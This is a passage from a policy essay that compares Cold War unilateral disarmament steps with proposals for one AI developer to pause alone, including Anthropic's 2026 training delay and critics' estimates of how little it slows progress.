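| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | A treaty banning them, and a larger secret Soviet programme | Public destruction of stocks; the treaty has no inspections |
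| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | Nuclear tests, for 19 months | No American halt; later, talks on verification | Seismometers |
| United States, 1991 | Ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and those on surface ships and attack submarines | Similar Soviet promises eight days later | No agreed inspections |
| South Africa, around 1990 | Six nuclear bombs | No matching step, as it had asked for none | International inspectors, afterwards |
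| Ukraine, 1992–96 | About 1,900 strategic warheads and many short-range ones | Reactor fuel, money and promises about its borders | Warheads went to Russia |

Richard Nixon lost little by renouncing biological weapons. His science advisers had found them slow, unreliable in the field and hard to store, and the United States had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It kept its chemical weapons, which officials thought more useful. Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty covering both kinds. By August 1970 American officials saw signs that the Soviet position was changing, and a year later the two governments published identical drafts of a ban on biological weapons alone.

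The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The United States had tried to make its own step believable by destroying its stocks in public view and inviting the Soviet health minister to a converted factory. But a Russian academic later told researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. The Soviet cheating would have mattered far more if the United States had needed biological weapons to deter an attack.

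Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and renewed the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before he ended it in February 1987. Reagan's officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had declared a similar halt in 1958 and resumed testing three years later. They also believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through its tests before the 1985 halt, and Reagan told reporters that it had none left to do. The United States was developing new weapons, including a missile defence that some officials thought Gorbachev wanted to hinder. A Soviet planning paper of 1986 suggests that those officials were partly right.

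Gorbachev wrote to Reagan privately about the halt but announced it publicly a day later, which American officials took as a sign that he wanted publicity more than agreement. Seismometers could detect all but the smallest explosions, and in 1986 American scientists set up their own instruments near the Soviet test site. According to Bidgood and Revill, the halt did not lead to a joint one but helped revive talks about testing. In 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

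The reply came much faster in 1991. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet weapons, and President George H. W. Bush wanted the short-range ones in safe storage. On 27 September he announced deep American cuts, which he intended to make whatever Moscow did. He had first sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts and further steps, including a one-year halt to nuclear tests. That halt encouraged Congress to pass one of its own in 1992, seven years after Reagan had rejected the idea, and the United States has not tested since.

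The two governments never wrote their cuts in short-range weapons into a treaty, and neither could inspect the other's cuts. Western analysts estimate that Russia still has more than a thousand such weapons.

South Africa had secretly built nuclear bombs. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the public only in 1993. Inspectors then compared the records of bomb material with what they found and accepted that the programme was over. By then Cuban troops had left Angola and the Cold War had ended, so the country had little left to deter. De Klerk's critics suspect that he also didn't want to leave the bombs to a black government.

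Ukraine inherited its nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. It bargained for more than two years over the terms of giving them up, so it did not disarm unilaterally in the sense that Russell or Lackey meant. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Many people have concluded from this that no country should ever give up nuclear weapons.

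That conclusion depends partly on what Ukraine controlled. Moscow held the codes needed to launch the missiles, so some analysts say that Ukraine gave up weapons it could not have used. Others reply that Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads, was home to many of the engineers who built the missiles, and could have gained full control in time. On either view, Ukraine gave up more a potential deterrent than a working one in 1994, so the case is stronger evidence against trusting a rival's promise than against scrapping an arsenal.

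### Giving up what one does not want

Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, argues that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed, but almost never ones they still valued. By the time they gave up a weapon, something newer had usually taken over its job. Her examples include biological weapons, crossbows, cavalry and zeppelins.

Her claim fits most of these cases. Nixon's advisers saw little use for biological weapons, and de Klerk's enemies were leaving. In 1991 the American navy already wanted to be rid of the nuclear missiles on its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser called one of the cancelled weapons "a terrible program". But the claim becomes true by definition if giving something up counts as proof that a state did not value it. What officials said at the time is better evidence, and it is more mixed. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary,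 and his staff thought the short-range weapons in Europe were essential for reassuring allies, but the president overruled them. Ukraine valued its warheads enough to demand something in return. States do sometimes give up what they value, but usually in exchange for something.

If Williams is broadly right, AI is a poor candidate for this kind of disarmament. Companies and governments value advanced AI more each year, and she suggests that an AI agent might one day devise the weapon that replaces nuclear ones. Her claim implies that a leading developer is unlikely to stop for good without getting something in return, but it is weaker evidence about whether a developer would accept a delay of a few weeks.

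### When rivals replied

From their three cases, Bidgood and Revill infer that a reply is more likely in certain conditions:

- Both sides have reached a similar stage in modernising their weapons. In 1991 both had largely finished, while in 1985 the Americans were still building.
- The step is costly and hard to reverse.
- The state that moves first explains the step privately before announcing it.
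- Both governments have reasons at home to cut. Bush faced a large budget deficit, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's reply would save 11 billion roubles.
- Some trust already exists.

The need for trust is a problem for Osgood's scheme, because he meant it for rivals that didn't trust each other. If rivals reciprocate mainly when relations are already good, moving first may be more a sign of improving relations than a cause. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing is the best evidence that moving first can improve relations, since historians think his persistence slowly reduced Western suspicion.

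Three cases are too few to settle this, as Bidgood and Revill acknowledge. The halt of 1985 and the cuts of 1991 differed in all five ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The cases are also famous partly because something came of them, and a list of unanswered offers would look less encouraging. In 2019, for example, Russia said it would not be the first to deploy medium-range missiles that a treaty had banned until then. NATO did not believe it, and the moratorium has since ended. But Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to the study, thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe for a time.

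In these respects the AI developers of 2026 are closer to the superpowers of 1985 than to those of 1991. None of them has finished building, and slowing down costs them money, whereas cutting missiles saved money. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test because it shakes the ground, but they cannot easily tell whether a busy data centre is training a new model or serving customers.

### Irving's conditional pause

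A conditional pause is a halt that one developer begins alone and ends if others do not follow. It resembles Osgood's scheme with a much larger opening move. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped research on capabilities and moves its staff to safety research and products. The halt may cover only its largest training runs, or small experiments as well. The company defines the halt by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits everybody. It also offers to work out a stronger common definition with other companies and governments.

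Irving argues that it is not easier to get companies to promise that they will pause if their rivals do, even though such a promise requires nothing of them until the rivals act. To keep the promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do. If a rival said it had stopped its large training runs, but its data centres were still busy and it was still hiring, a board that would lose billions by stopping would probably ask for more proof, and the rival's board would be doing the same.

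Irving's order of events avoids part of this problem because a company can stop based on what it knows about its own work. But it still needs evidence about its rivals to decide whether to resume. The pause will be short if the company resumes whenever it is in doubt, but the company may lose its lead if it waits for proof that the others are still training.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would make a failed test for dangerous capabilities the signal to pause. The developer whose model fails would pause the relevant work, and the other developers would pause related work once they learned of the result. Nobody would resume until adequate safety measures were in place. A failed test is easier to recognise than a rival's intentions, but the scheme needs companies to agree on the tests beforehand and report their own failures.

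A developer whose conditional pause fails loses time but keeps its place in the field. If a company is four months ahead and stops for two while its rivals keep up their pace, it still has a two-month lead when it starts again. It can therefore justify a pause with a smaller chance of bringing about a general halt than it would need to justify closing for good. But a rival that knows the pause will last two months can wait for it to end. The pause works best on rivals that would also like to stop and are held back only by the fear of stopping alone, which is how Altman and Hassabis have described themselves.

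### Pausing before the talks

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a similar sequence for dealing with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The first step is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the pause is serious. The second is to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems set on racing regardless. It should then go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while other measures slow China down.

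Osgood would have started with something smaller than a full pause. Lifland starts with one because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead could last, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on how long the talks take. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so if China kept up its pace, six months of talks would use up at least half of it. Gorbachev could wait 19 months for an answer because his country risked little by not testing.

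The possibility that Washington might resume development gives Beijing a reason to negotiate, which a permanent halt would not. It also gives Beijing a reason to prolong the talks while its own developers catch up, so Washington would need a deadline or some way to monitor those developers.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced restraint of a much smaller kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", largely for the reasons he had given in September. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Meanwhile it had done three things:

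- It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to guard it better against theft. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident had prompted this.
- It was moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
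- It would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. This was an experiment, and a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model. The wait is meant to slow development, since each new model helps build the next.

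Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with an essay. It proposed shared safety standards for stronger models and limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz mentions no new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

But OpenAI had already delayed training in August and September, so Anthropic's delay might be a response. Neither company said it was responding to the other. OpenAI cited its own models' behaviour, and Anthropic cited a higher standard of safety. An outsider seeing three delays in four months cannot tell whether the companies are responding to each other or just ran into similar problems, which is the kind of ambiguity Irving had in mind.

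Admitting outside evaluators is a clearer case of a step that others followed. Altman matched Anthropic's September promise to admit them, Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He thinks good practices spread mainly through recruitment, because companies become more interested in a safety practice when people who turned them down say they chose Anthropic for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also draws others into the race for superintelligence. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model, so it is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

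### Whether the steps are too small

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. He calculates that if an AI nobody can stop is six model generations away, and no progress happens during each wait, Anthropic would delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping.

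More detailed estimates of the delay are even lower. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait itself because the wait recurs with each new model. It is shorter than Häggström's 84 days at least partly because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects the wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

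Lifland is even less impressed by the six-week delay in pretraining. Because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, he estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the same delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

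These two judgements are hard to reconcile. Rivals should take the delay seriously as a signal if Anthropic loses six weeks of its lead, but much less so if research goes on almost as before and the loss is a few days. Anthropic most likely gives up more in sales than in research, because a product that arrives six weeks late earns nothing in those weeks. That is a real sacrifice for a company that had raised $81 billion from new shareholders eleven days earlier, but it does little to slow the technology. Moving 100 researchers to alignment may matter more, since they cannot improve capabilities while they work on it.

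Häggström also objects that, as he reads Amodei's essay, Anthropic will adopt the 60-to-90-day wait only if its competitors are guaranteed to do the same. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. If Anthropic is on that course, he is right that 14 days is a poor response. But the criticism is less persuasive to someone who accepts Alexander's view that a careful company's lead is itself a protection.

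Osgood meant opening moves to be small, but he would have objected that this one is vague about what should follow. Anthropic can begin its training run in January and end its experiment whenever it likes, so the measures are easy to reverse and not tied to any particular reply. It could make them more useful without making them larger by, for example, offering to wait 30 days as soon as OpenAI waits 14, and letting the evaluators inside both companies confirm the waits. A lawyer would need to approve the offer first, because of the antitrust risk that Valassis ran into.
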